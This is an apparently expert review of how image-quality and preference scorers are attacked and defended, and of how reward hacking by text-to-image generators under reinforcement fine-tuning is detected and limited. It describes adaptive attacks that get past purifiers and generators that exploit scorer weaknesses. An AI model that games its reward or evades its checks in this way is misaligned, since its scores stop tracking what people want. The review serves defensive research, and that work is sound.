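*Guardians of Image Quality* tests 25 defences, 17 of them purification methods, against 14 attacks on seven no-reference metrics. Nine of the attacks use the metric's gradient and five are black-box. The researchers attacked 1,000 varied photographs from KonIQ-10k at three strengths, producing more than 215,000 attacked images for the non-adaptive tests. For the adaptive tests, they built each differentiable defence into the metric and attacked the two together.

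The table shows some of the purification results, averaged over attacks and metrics. Correlation means rank correlation with human ratings. The score error is the average difference between the metric's score for the attacked image after purification and its score for the original image without purification, as a share of the metric's range.

| Defence | Correlation, clean images | Score error, fixed attack | Correlation, fixed attack | Score error, adaptive attack | Correlation, adaptive attack |
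|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60.3% | 0.453 | – | – |
| Mirroring | 0.768 | 9.8% | 0.710 | 88.3% | 0.356 |
| JPEG | 0.735 | 10.6% | 0.718 | – | – |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 11.9% | 0.703 | 32.4% | 0.651 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 16.8% | 0.693 | 55.7% | 0.567 |
| Cropping | 0.706 | 16.0% | 0.575 | 22.2% | 0.441 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 0.703 | 29.3% | 0.576 | 37.2% | 0.552 |
| FCN filter | 0.699 | 26.8% | 0.537 | 87.1% | 0.177 |
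| Resizing | 0.688 | 14.1% | 0.598 | 81.1% | 0.241 |
| Rotation | 0.667 | 10.7% | 0.582 | 19.2% | 0.502 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 18.3% | 0.347 | 49.2% | 0.278 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17.5% | 0.549 | 27.6% | 0.466 |

Mirroring the image works almost perfectly against fixed attacks, takes a hundredth of a millisecond and doesn't reduce accuracy. It is useless against adaptive attacks, because the attacker can compute the perturbation for the mirrored image and then mirror it back. The defended metric should be about as easy to attack as the undefended one, so mirroring can't explain why the error is 88.3% with mirroring under adaptive attack and only 60.3% without a defence. The fixed and adaptive tests must differ in some other way, so small differences between their columns mean little.

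Ordinary JPEG has no result under adaptive attack because its rounding leaves no useful gradient to follow. An attacker could probably use the differentiable version's gradient instead, so the missing result isn't evidence of resistance. The differentiable version kept the highest correlation under adaptive attack. But its gradient only approximates the effect of rounding, which may have made the attack slightly less accurate without removing the metric's weakness.

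Rotation and cropping had the smallest errors under adaptive attacks. The researchers attribute this to randomness, since the attacker can't know the angle or crop in advance. But an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

Blurring cut the score error from 60.3% to 18.3%, removing most of the attack's effect, which supports using blur to diagnose adversarial exploits. As a defence, though, it did more harm than good, because it also erased detail that the metrics use to rank images and left the correlation lower than with no defence. DiffPure has a similar drawback on clean images and takes 2.6 seconds per image.

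The results behind these averages vary widely. The 60.3% error without a defence has a reported spread of 56.6 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that no defence works in every scenario. They also chose the settings for each purifier that gave the best correlation under fixed attacks, so other settings might do better under adaptive attacks.

### Training the metric to have smaller gradients

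Another approach is to retrain the metric so that its score responds less to small changes. The largest gain from a small perturbation is roughly the budget times the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, so *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models* adds a penalty on that norm to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{quality}} + \lambda\left(\frac{f(x+h\,\text{sign}(g))-f(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

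The first term is the metric's usual loss and $g$ is its gradient at the image $x$. Penalising the exact norm would require differentiating the gradient, which is slow for large networks. The method instead estimates the norm by moving every pixel value a small step $h$ in the direction that raises the score and dividing the resulting change in score by $h$.

The numerator equals the gain from a single-step FGSM attack with budget $h$, so the training penalises the success of one of the four attacks the researchers then tested it with. The table gives results for that attack before and after the new training. The score change is a root-mean-square value on a 100-point scale.

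| Metric | Correlation, clean images | Score change under FGSM | Correlation under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 19.2 → 7.9 | 0.021 → 0.810 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | 32.8 → 19.1 | −0.318 → 0.200 |
| Linearity | 0.832 → 0.820 | 48.1 → 37.0 | −0.375 → −0.347 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 15.5 → 6.6 | 0.417 → 0.772 |

HyperIQA improved most but also lost the most accuracy on clean images. After the training, attacks moved Linearity's scores less, but it still ranked attacked images worse than random. HyperIQA also did better against iterated attacks at every strength tested, which is stronger evidence because the training had penalised only a single step.

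Reducing the step size $h$ from 0.01 to 0.001 cut DBCNN's score change under FGSM from 19.1 to 7.4, but the correlation on clean images fell from 0.856 to 0.788.

When the defence is part of the metric's weights, any attack that uses the retrained metric's gradient is automatically adaptive. The FGSM figures are therefore comparable with the adaptive purification results, not the fixed ones.

### Adversarial training without human ratings

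Adversarial training goes further by attacking the metric during training and teaching it to score the attacked images correctly. With weights $\omega$, a label $y$ for each image and a training loss $\ell$, it solves

$$\min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|d_i|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\omega(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Unlike a classifier's label, an image's correct quality rating may change when an attack alters the image. Having people re-rate millions of changing images is impractical, but keeping the original ratings would train the metric not to lower its score for real damage.

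The usual solution is to lower the rating according to how far the image has moved from the original, as measured by a full-reference metric. *Guardians of Image Quality* tried SSIM and LPIPS for this, with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, on the metrics Linearity and KonCept. SSIM with the smallest budget worked best. Larger budgets made the metrics less robust overall but more accurate on clean images, the reverse of the usual pattern for classifiers.

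Using SSIM also builds SSIM's errors into the labels. A metric trained on them may learn to score damage as SSIM does, even where people would disagree.

### Changing the architecture

Meleshin and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by changing the network itself. They add a block built around an orthogonal layer, which preserves distances. If an attack changes the layer's input by $\delta$, then for an orthogonal layer $H$,

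$$\lVert H(x+\delta)-Hx\rVert_2 = \lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

so the layer can't amplify the change. The block first reshapes the data into a square and reduces the number of channels, then applies the orthogonal layer to their frequencies. After adding the block, the researchers remove 10% of the network's weights and retrain it briefly.

Placing the block near the end of Linearity barely changed the correlation with human ratings, which fell from 0.926 to 0.923. Placing it at the start disrupted what the pretrained layers had learned, and the correlation fell to 0.766. But an orthogonal layer near the end doesn't stop the layers before it from amplifying a perturbation.

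The table compares this design with the two training methods. Each gain is the area under the curve of score gain against budget, for budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, so lower is better.

| Metric and defence | Correlation, clean images | Gain, one step | Gain, eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, none | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.821 |
| Linearity, smaller gradients | 0.904 | 0.305 | 1.479 |
| Linearity, adversarial training | 0.855 | 0.365 | 1.373 |
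| Linearity, new architecture | 0.921 | 0.261 | 1.481 |
| KonCept, none | 0.915 | 0.359 | 1.190 |
| KonCept, smaller gradients | 0.794 | 0.122 | 0.250 |
| KonCept, adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| KonCept, new architecture | 0.884 | 0.244 | 0.534 |
| TReS, none | 0.918 | 0.300 | 1.086 |
| TReS, smaller gradients | 0.887 | 0.307 | 0.748 |
| TReS, adversarial training | 0.886 | 0.357 | 1.085 |
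| TReS, new architecture | 0.919 | 0.314 | 1.084 |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the gains on KonCept but lowered correlation by 0.1. It gave TReS no protection against either attack. The new architecture kept the most accuracy in every case, but it also left TReS as vulnerable as before. Meleshin and colleagues nevertheless describe it as effective for all the models they tested.

With any of the three defences, an eight-step attack on Linearity still gained more than three times as much as a one-step attack on the undefended version. A single-step test can therefore make a defence look far more effective than it is against an attacker who keeps optimising.

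The figures for adversarial training are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same study, the adversarially trained Linearity metric has a gain of −0.209, meaning that attacks lowered its score, while the undefended version has the same gain as here, 0.409.

Both training methods slow training but hardly affect scoring time. On the Linearity metric, each pass through the training data took 1.8 times as long with adversarial training and 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty. With the new block, training took 1.8 times as long and scoring time nearly tripled, before weights were removed to try to offset the slowdown.

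### Median smoothing and its guarantee

The defences described so far have no proof that they can withstand a stronger attack. A certified defence has a proven limit on how far an attack of a given size can move the score.

Randomised smoothing does this by scoring many noisy copies of an image. For a quality metric, the median of those scores is a natural choice because a few extreme values barely affect it. Write

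$$G(x)=\operatorname{median}\big[f(x+r)\big], \qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $r$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value. Let $q_p(x)$ be the score that a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$ fall below. Then for every change $u$ with total size $\lVert u\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$,

$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;G(x+u)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

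where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. Changing the image by $u$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $u$. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the median can't move far.

For example, if $\varepsilon$ is twice $\sigma$, the limits are the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. Suppose 2.3% of the noisy copies score below 52 and 97.7% score below 58. Then no change within the permitted size can move the median below 52 or above 58, whatever the attacker knows. In practice, software estimates the percentiles from a finite number of copies, so the limits hold with high probability rather than certainty.

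The main drawback is lower accuracy, because the added noise counts as damage in a quality metric's score. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) therefore pass each noisy copy through a small denoising network before scoring it. They train the network to remove the noise, to preserve the metric's original scores and to rank images as people do. They tested the full method, DMS-IQA, on five metrics with 2,000 noisy copies per image.

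With noise of $\sigma=0.18$, or about 46 brightness steps, plain median smoothing lowered the average correlation with human ratings on KonIQ-10k by 0.384. An ordinary denoiser reduced this loss to 0.143, and DMS-IQA reduced it to 0.085. Scoring an image took about 300 times as long as with the undefended metric.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes. At this noise level, Shumitskaya and colleagues certify changes with a total size of up to 0.36. Spread evenly over a 512 by 384 pixel image, that is about an eighth of one brightness step per colour value. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a total of about 12, more than 30 times the certified size.

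An attack on the undefended metrics, within the certified size, raised their scores by an average of 5.0% of their range. The same attacked images raised DMS-IQA scores by only 0.14%. The attack was not adapted to DMS-IQA, but the certificate limits any adaptive attack of the same size to an average rise of about 2.1%.

*Guardians of Image Quality* tests six smoothing methods, including four that sort scores into quality classes and take a majority vote among the noisy copies. The best of them, DensePure, cleans each copy with a diffusion model and kept a correlation of 0.76 under attack. But the tests used only ten images per attack, and each class covers a tenth of the score range, so smaller score changes may not show up.

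### Optimising an image through a smoothed metric

Shumitskaya and colleagues also tested whether a smoothed metric makes a better optimisation target. They added noise to 100 images, then adjusted the pixels in 1,000 small steps to raise the DBCNN score, with a light penalty on squared error. For the smoothed versions, they used 100 noisy copies at each step.

The root-mean-square error fell from 0.2 to 0.173 with ordinary DBCNN, 0.176 with plain median smoothing, 0.170 with the ordinary denoiser and 0.159 with DMS-IQA. Smoothing alone therefore didn't improve on ordinary DBCNN. Since the task was to remove noise, the gradient of DMS-IQA's denoiser may have supplied much of the improvement. The study measured only pixel error, so it doesn't show which pictures people would prefer.

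### Adding noise to features instead of pixels

*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) avoids damaging the picture by adding noise after the metric's backbone has processed the clean image. A small added network reduces the backbone's output to 512 numbers between 0 and 1, and the method adds noise to many copies of these numbers. Another small network scores each copy, and the median is the final score. The backbone runs only once and needs no retraining.

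On KonIQ-10k, three metrics defended with FS-IQA, which adds noise to the features, had an average correlation of 0.91 with human ratings at every noise level. With DMS-IQA, which adds noise to the pixels, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.70 as the noise increased. These results don't show that FS-IQA is more accurate for the same protection, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the features isn't equivalent to the same amount in the pixels.

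To turn the guarantee for features into one for pixels, the method estimates how strongly the image affects the features. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and $\sigma_f$ is the noise level, the certified size is

$$\varepsilon_x=\frac{\sigma_f}{\lVert J\rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert J\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change. This relies on a linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes, so the result is an estimate and not a strict guarantee. When the factor is close to zero, the formula would promise an implausibly large safe region, and the method declines to certify the image. This happened for 1.5% of images.

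Computing the matrix is slow. FS-IQA takes 6.9 seconds per image with a certificate and 33 milliseconds without one. DMS-IQA takes 7.4 seconds without a certificate. Without a certificate, FS-IQA is fast enough to use during training, but it does not make the backbone's features harder to change.

Shumitskaya and colleagues also tried larger attacks on KonCept, using ten gradient steps. The undefended scores rose by up to 60%, while the defended scores fell. Their description suggests that they computed the perturbations on the undefended metric, which would make these fixed attacks.

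### Robust similarity metrics

Full-reference metrics are easier to train for robustness because an invisible change probably won't alter people's choices between two images. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrained the layer weights of LPIPS while attacking one of the two altered images in each comparison, and kept the human choice as the label.

They then attacked the new metric with a budget of 8/255. Averaged over the six kinds of distortion in the LPIPS dataset, agreement with human judgments rose from 59.9% to 62.4% under attack and fell from 69.8% to 69.2% on clean images. Random guessing would give about 50%.

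Even that small gain depends on a weak test. When Croce and colleagues attacked R-LPIPS on the same dataset with half the budget but 100 steps, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. They changed the original image instead of an altered one, so the tests aren't identical, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

LipSim limits the metric's sensitivity by design. Ghazanfari and colleagues built it from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, then scaled each image's vector to length 1. As a result, for any change $\delta$ to one image,

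$$|d(x_1+\delta,x_2)-d(x_1,x_2)|\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

where $d$ is LipSim's distance. They trained the network to imitate DreamSim's image vectors, then fine-tuned it on NIGHT, the dataset of human similarity judgements, to widen the gap between the closer and the more distant image. Unlike smoothing, this guarantee needs no noisy copies.

LipSim's guarantee is also of little use for larger changes. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 4/255 gives a total change (L2 norm) of about 6.1, while LipSim's distance can never exceed 2. Only experiments can show how robust LipSim is to changes of this size.

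Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder instead. Their main method, FARE, attacks each training image and teaches the new encoder $\phi$ to give the attacked version the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one:

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{|d_i|\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+d)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

This needs no human labels at all. The table shows accuracy on NIGHT before and during an attack with a budget of 4/255.

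| Metric | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Robust CLIP ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned on NIGHT | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Robust training also improved accuracy on clean images, which is unusual. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features people can't see, bringing the metric closer to human judgement. Robust training did reduce accuracy when they used the same encoders to classify images. More attack steps and a black-box attack didn't lower the measured robustness much, so it doesn't seem to be an artefact of misleading gradients.

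The robustness is much weaker for fine distortions. The images in NIGHT differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects, while those in the LPIPS dataset differ in blur, noise and similar damage. On the LPIPS dataset, robust CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 73.2% on clean images but only 14.2% under attack. A quality metric has to judge this kind of damage, so the NIGHT results may overstate how robust it would be.

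Results with robust CLIP encoders are more encouraging for scorers that judge content or style. Croce and colleagues also attacked LAION's detector of unsafe images, a small network on top of CLIP ViT-L/14. A direct attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy on unsafe images to zero. The LAION aesthetic predictor has nearly the same design. FARE trains a robust encoder whose vectors stay close to CLIP's originals, so the predictor could in principle use that encoder without new ratings.

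### What appears when someone maximises a robust score

Croce and colleagues also started from a noisy grey image and adjusted its pixels until its vector matched that of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result was noise with a very high CLIP similarity to the photograph. With the robust encoder, the result was recognisable as the photograph, with the right subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes even small lettering. They used ConvNeXt-B, which represents a whole image with only 640 numbers.

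When the search used a text prompt as the target, ordinary CLIP again produced mostly noise, while the robust encoder produced clear features of the paintings and people named in the prompts. These pictures were less realistic than the ones matched to photographs.

The second search amounts to maximising CLIPScore without a generator to keep the picture realistic. With the robust encoder, a higher score requires visible content that fits the prompt. Anyone who maximises a scorer, whether by editing pixels or training a generator, therefore has a reason to want robust gradients even without an attacker.

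Robust gradients don't prevent exploited tastes, though, and Croce and colleagues leave the encoder's use for guiding generators to future work.

### Why adaptive attacks are the relevant test for training

Fixed attacks resemble the case where a developer trains a generator on an undefended scorer and uses the defended version only to check the results. The generator could not adapt to the defence during training, so even mirroring the pictures might reveal that some of the gain in score is false.

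Once the developer trains on the defended score, the defence becomes part of the objective. For a purifier $P$ and a generator $G_\theta$, direct reward fine-tuning follows

$$\nabla_\theta f\big(P(G_\theta)\big)=J_G^\top J_P^\top\nabla f$$

where $J_G$ contains the derivatives of the picture with respect to the generator's weights and $J_P$ those of the purified picture with respect to the unpurified one. This is the gradient of an adaptive attack, passed on to the weights. If the purifier only mirrors the picture, the generator can learn the mirrored version of the same exploit.

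Blocking the metric's gradient doesn't stop policy-gradient fine-tuning, which uses only the final score and so can reward pictures that fool the metric even after JPEG compression. Random cropping or rotation also becomes less of an obstacle over thousands of updates, because training averages over the random draws. To raise the average score, a change has to work across most of those draws. This favours visible changes, which may improve the picture or may only exploit the metric's biases.

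A certificate doesn't remove this pressure either. It limits how much the score can change near a given picture, but many small training updates can move the generator's output much further.

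## Defences tried while training generators

Developers of text-to-image generators have mostly built defences against exploits they could see, such as saturated colour, garbled text and missing objects. Some defences change the scorer's training data, some add more scorers, and some limit how far the generator can move from its starting point. Few closely resemble the defences used for image quality metrics. Researchers have rarely asked people to compare results with and without a given defence.

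### Noise and colour changes in the scorer's training

The company Arena runs a public leaderboard on which people vote between pictures from two unnamed generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million of these votes to train the Arena reward model, a preference reward model built on the language model Qwen3.6-27B.

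One defence changed each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation at random by up to 5% during training and shifted its hue slightly. It also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps. The aim was to make the scorer less sensitive to low-level image statistics.

The most similar defence for metrics is adversarial training, but random noise is a far weaker test than a computed perturbation. In the earlier worked example, noise at this level would typically change the score by about 0.0004, while an attack that moved every pixel value by the same 0.005 would change it by about 0.29. Training on noisy pictures therefore probably does little to reduce the scorer's gradients. The colour changes may make the scorer ignore small shifts in saturation, but generators probably learn to exaggerate colour by well over 5%.

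Ban and colleagues didn't train a version of the scorer without these changes, so their effect is unknown. The changes weren't enough to prevent over-optimisation. The team fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, using DiffusionNFT. This method trains a generator towards its own high-scoring pictures and away from its low-scoring ones, without using the scorer's gradient. With the Arena scorer as the only reward, the pictures matched their prompts less well as training went on. A second generator, Ideogram 4, did worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash, as the judge, chose the fine-tuned model's pictures over the original's only 26.6% of the time, even though the team had added a reward for correct text.

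### A veto on known exploits

Ban and colleagues then added two checklists, which a vision-language model fills in for each picture. The first has 18 questions on average and covers everything the prompt asks for. The second covers unrequested content and applies only to prompts that leave no room for additions.

The team examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring exploits. It wrote garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it made pictures photorealistic when the prompt named another style. A new run added a detector for each exploit. If $z$ is the picture's standardised preference score, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the preference part of the reward becomes

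$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

The generator gets no reward for a picture's above-average preference score if the picture contains garbled text, but it gets no bonus for leaving the text out. The photorealism detector compares each picture with one that the original generator made for the same prompt. It does this twice, once in each order, which adds two model calls per picture.

The table shows how often two judge models preferred pictures from fine-tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev to pictures from the original. Each figure is for the best of five checkpoints. The team chose that checkpoint on the same 1,000 prompts used to calculate the figure, so the figures are somewhat too high.

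| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena scorer alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| With the checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| With both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| With both checklists and the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the weights from the last two runs | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The veto made no clear difference to the overall win rate. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the runs with and without it both won 56.3% of comparisons. With the veto, pictures won more often for clean text and a close match with the prompt, and less often for composition and style. That difference may be why averaging the weights of the two runs worked better than either run alone.

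How the detectors entered the reward mattered more. When the team gave pictures a bonus for passing the detectors instead of using a veto, the win rate with Gemini fell to 52.6%. Realism rose when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward as a bonus, so a bonus doesn't always do harm.

People voted on two of these generators on the Arena leaderboard. The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133, the version trained with both checklists 1,190, and the version with averaged weights 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point gain means the averaged version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. This is good evidence that the full method improves pictures. But nobody voted on the version trained with the veto alone, and the 12-point gap between the two trained versions is within the margin of error.

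The recipe takes a lot of compute. Each update required scoring 1,152 pictures, and training FLUX.2-dev took 150 updates on 32 GPUs. The team ran each experiment only once.

### Updating the scorer against the generator

A fixed scorer keeps its weaknesses for as long as the generator trains on it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, proposed Adv-GRPO, which retrains the scorer during the run. With PickScore as the scorer, the training loop works as follows:

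1. Stable Diffusion 3 makes 16 pictures for a prompt, and PickScore scores them.
2. A GRPO update makes the higher-scoring pictures more likely.
3. The program compares the generated pictures' average score with that of reference pictures from a different generator, Qwen-Image.
4. If the generated pictures score higher, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder.

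The retraining minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\log R(x_r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1-R(x_g)\big)\big]$$

where $R$ is the scorer's output, $x_r$ a reference picture and $x_g$ a generated one. This raises the scores of the references and lowers those of the generated pictures.

As in adversarial training, the scorer learns from images that fool it. Here the generator supplies those images, so they can contain visible exploits such as saturated colour as well as faint patterns. Adv-GRPO also avoids having to rate altered images, but only by labelling every generated picture as bad. The scorer may therefore learn to tell Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Qwen-Image's, and the generator may partly learn to imitate Qwen-Image.

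Adv-GRPO raised the generator's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, nearly matching the 22.82 that Flow-GRPO reached with a fixed scorer. Experts preferred the Adv-GRPO pictures to Flow-GRPO's for image quality in 70% of comparisons, and because the two scores were so close, weaker optimisation can't explain the difference. Experts also preferred the look of the Adv-GRPO pictures to those from the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 72.6% of comparisons. Some reward hacking remained, however, as Mao and colleagues note that training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality.

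Twelve experts took part, with 100 prompts for each reward setting. The study's total of 12,000 judgements implies that all twelve judged every pair, but the supplement to *The Image as Its Own Reward* describes three experts per question, so the margin of error is uncertain.

The paper's most striking result came from training with the accuracy of text in the picture as the reward. A text reader applies fixed rules, so the team left it unchanged and added a second reward for CLIP similarity to the reference pictures. Experts preferred the look of the team's pictures to that of Flow-GRPO's 85.3% of the time, and both methods reached a text accuracy of 0.91. The result is evidence for combining rewards, or staying close to good examples, rather than for retraining the scorer.

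Mao and colleagues also replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a later version of the DINO encoder. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the classifier to tell reference pictures from generated ones, updating it ten times for each update of the generator. Experts preferred the look of the resulting images to that of the original model's images 72.4% of the time. They also preferred the new images to those from a generator trained directly on the reference pictures more than 70% of the time, for both looks and quality. This suggests that simple imitation can't explain the whole gain, at least in this version.

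Adv-GRPO needs good reference pictures, although 200 worked about as well as 1,000 with DINOv2. Training ran for about 1,000 steps on eight H100 GPUs. According to the supplement, the generated pictures scored above the references throughout training. If that includes the PickScore run, the check in step 4 triggered every time, and retraining never made the scorer rate the references higher. The team didn't measure whether retraining made PickScore harder to attack.

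### Penalising distance from the original model

A more common defence leaves the scorer alone and penalises the generator for drifting from its original state. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[f(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the generator's distribution of pictures, $\pi_0$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Metric defences have no close counterpart because a metric's developer can't control which images an attacker submits, whereas a trainer controls the generator.

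The best possible solution shows what the penalty can and can't do. For any two pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{f(x_1)-f(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the original model was equally likely to make either picture, but the scorer wrongly gives $x_1$ an extra 0.1. With $\beta=0.04$, the trained model makes $x_1$ about 12 times as often as the other picture. The penalty discourages pictures that the original model would rarely have made, such as strange noise, but gives little protection against exploits that model already produced fairly often, such as vivid colour or a malformed hand.

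In experiments, the penalty mainly slows training. Liang and colleagues found similar reward hacking in runs with and without it once the runs had reached similar scores, although they judged this by looking at the pictures themselves. When Mao and colleagues added the penalty to Flow-GRPO, PickScore rose only from the original model's 21.70 to 21.84. Comparing runs after equal numbers of training steps can therefore make the penalty look more protective than it is.

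The penalty can also limit real improvement. *GARDO* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten. The original model drew the right number 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without the penalty, but only to 9% with the penalty set at $\beta=0.04$.

### Distrusting scores that other scorers don't support

*GARDO* therefore applies the penalty only to pictures whose scores look suspicious. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch that the picture beats on the trained scorer, $w(f(x))$, and the same share on two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The difference is the picture's uncertainty:

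$$U(x)=w(f(x))-\tfrac12\big[w(f_1(x))+w(f_2(x))\big]$$

A picture that beats 90% of the batch on the trained scorer but an average of 30% on the two other scorers has an uncertainty of 0.6. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty. The generator never trains directly on the two other scorers.

The method also regularly resets the reference model $\pi_0$ to the current generator, so that the penalty doesn't limit later improvement. It gives more weight to good pictures that differ from the others made for the same prompt. The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval.

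| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every picture ($\beta=0.01$) | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety weighting | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of the run without a penalty and avoided most of that run's loss on HPSv3. The variety weighting accounted for part of this benefit. PickScore and HPSv3 still ended slightly below their starting values. When the reward was text accuracy, GARDO reached 0.92 after 600 steps with no loss on PickScore or HPSv3. In the counting test, the model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time.

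The study reports no tests with human viewers. Its "unseen" measures include the LAION predictor and ImageReward, but training uses both to determine where the penalty applies, so PickScore and HPSv3 are better evidence. The method adds little computation because both additional scorers are lightweight. An update took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, including image generation.

The metric defence most similar to GARDO's test is FS-IQA's rule of not certifying an image when its estimate of the safe region is implausible. GARDO's test is more practical for training, but it can only find exploits on which the scorers disagree. It might not flag the over-saturated pictures that Janus-Pro made after training on HPSv2, because the LAION score, one of GARDO's two checks, also rose.

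### Combining scorers

Training on several scorers at once should help when an exploit raises one score and lowers another. But it may only delay reward hacking, as it did when Liang and colleagues added HPSv2.1 to GenEval. Combining rewards also slows progress on each one. In Liang and colleagues' runs on three rewards, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.92, compared with 0.98 when trained on GenEval alone.

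Training on a simple weighted sum of scorers can perform poorly. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by following the gradients of four scorers (CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP). Training on the best weighted sum improved 13.4% of pictures on all four scorers, slightly fewer than the 13.7% from training on HP alone. Averaging the weights of four generators, each trained on one scorer, improved 11.2%.

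PG-OT limits how high training pushes the scores for each prompt. Before training, the original generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and all four scorers rate them. The method keeps the pictures that no other picture equals or beats on every scorer, and trains the generator towards those pictures' scores. GPT-4o also inspects pictures during training. If it finds signs of collapse, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. Once only the more reliable scorers remain, the targets can rise as the generator makes better pictures.

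Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's pictures to the original model's 76.3% of the time, and to those from one of the weighted sums 79.6% of the time. The weighted sum may therefore have produced no real improvement, although the study doesn't report a direct comparison with the original model. Preparing the targets took two hours, about 12% of the total training time, and each update took 3% longer.

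It isn't clear which part of PG-OT protects against reward hacking, because the full method also discards scorers. Judging by the attacks on DreamSim, combining scorers may give little protection when training follows their gradients.

### Comparing pictures in pairs

Because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, a meaningless difference can become a large update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and propose it as a root cause of reward hacking. Their method uses a model that picks the better of two pictures, and the reward for picture $i$ is its win rate in a group of $G$:

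$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j)$$

One argument for using win rates is that they range from 0 to 1, which avoids dividing by a tiny number. This is incomplete, because the method still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 whether the pictures differ greatly or hardly at all.

Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. Suppose seven of eight pictures have equal scores and the eighth scores higher. With ordinary scores, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.65, however small its lead. With win rates, the best picture has an advantage of only 1.53 if the comparison model ranks all eight consistently. But if the model reliably ranks an exploit above the other pictures, the exploit still gets the highest advantage.

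An experiment in *GARDO* helps test the explanation by removing the division by the spread. With text accuracy as the reward and no distance penalty, this change raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, still far below the original model's 9.70, so most of the damage in that run had another cause. The division may matter more with preference scorers, whose scores are often closer together.

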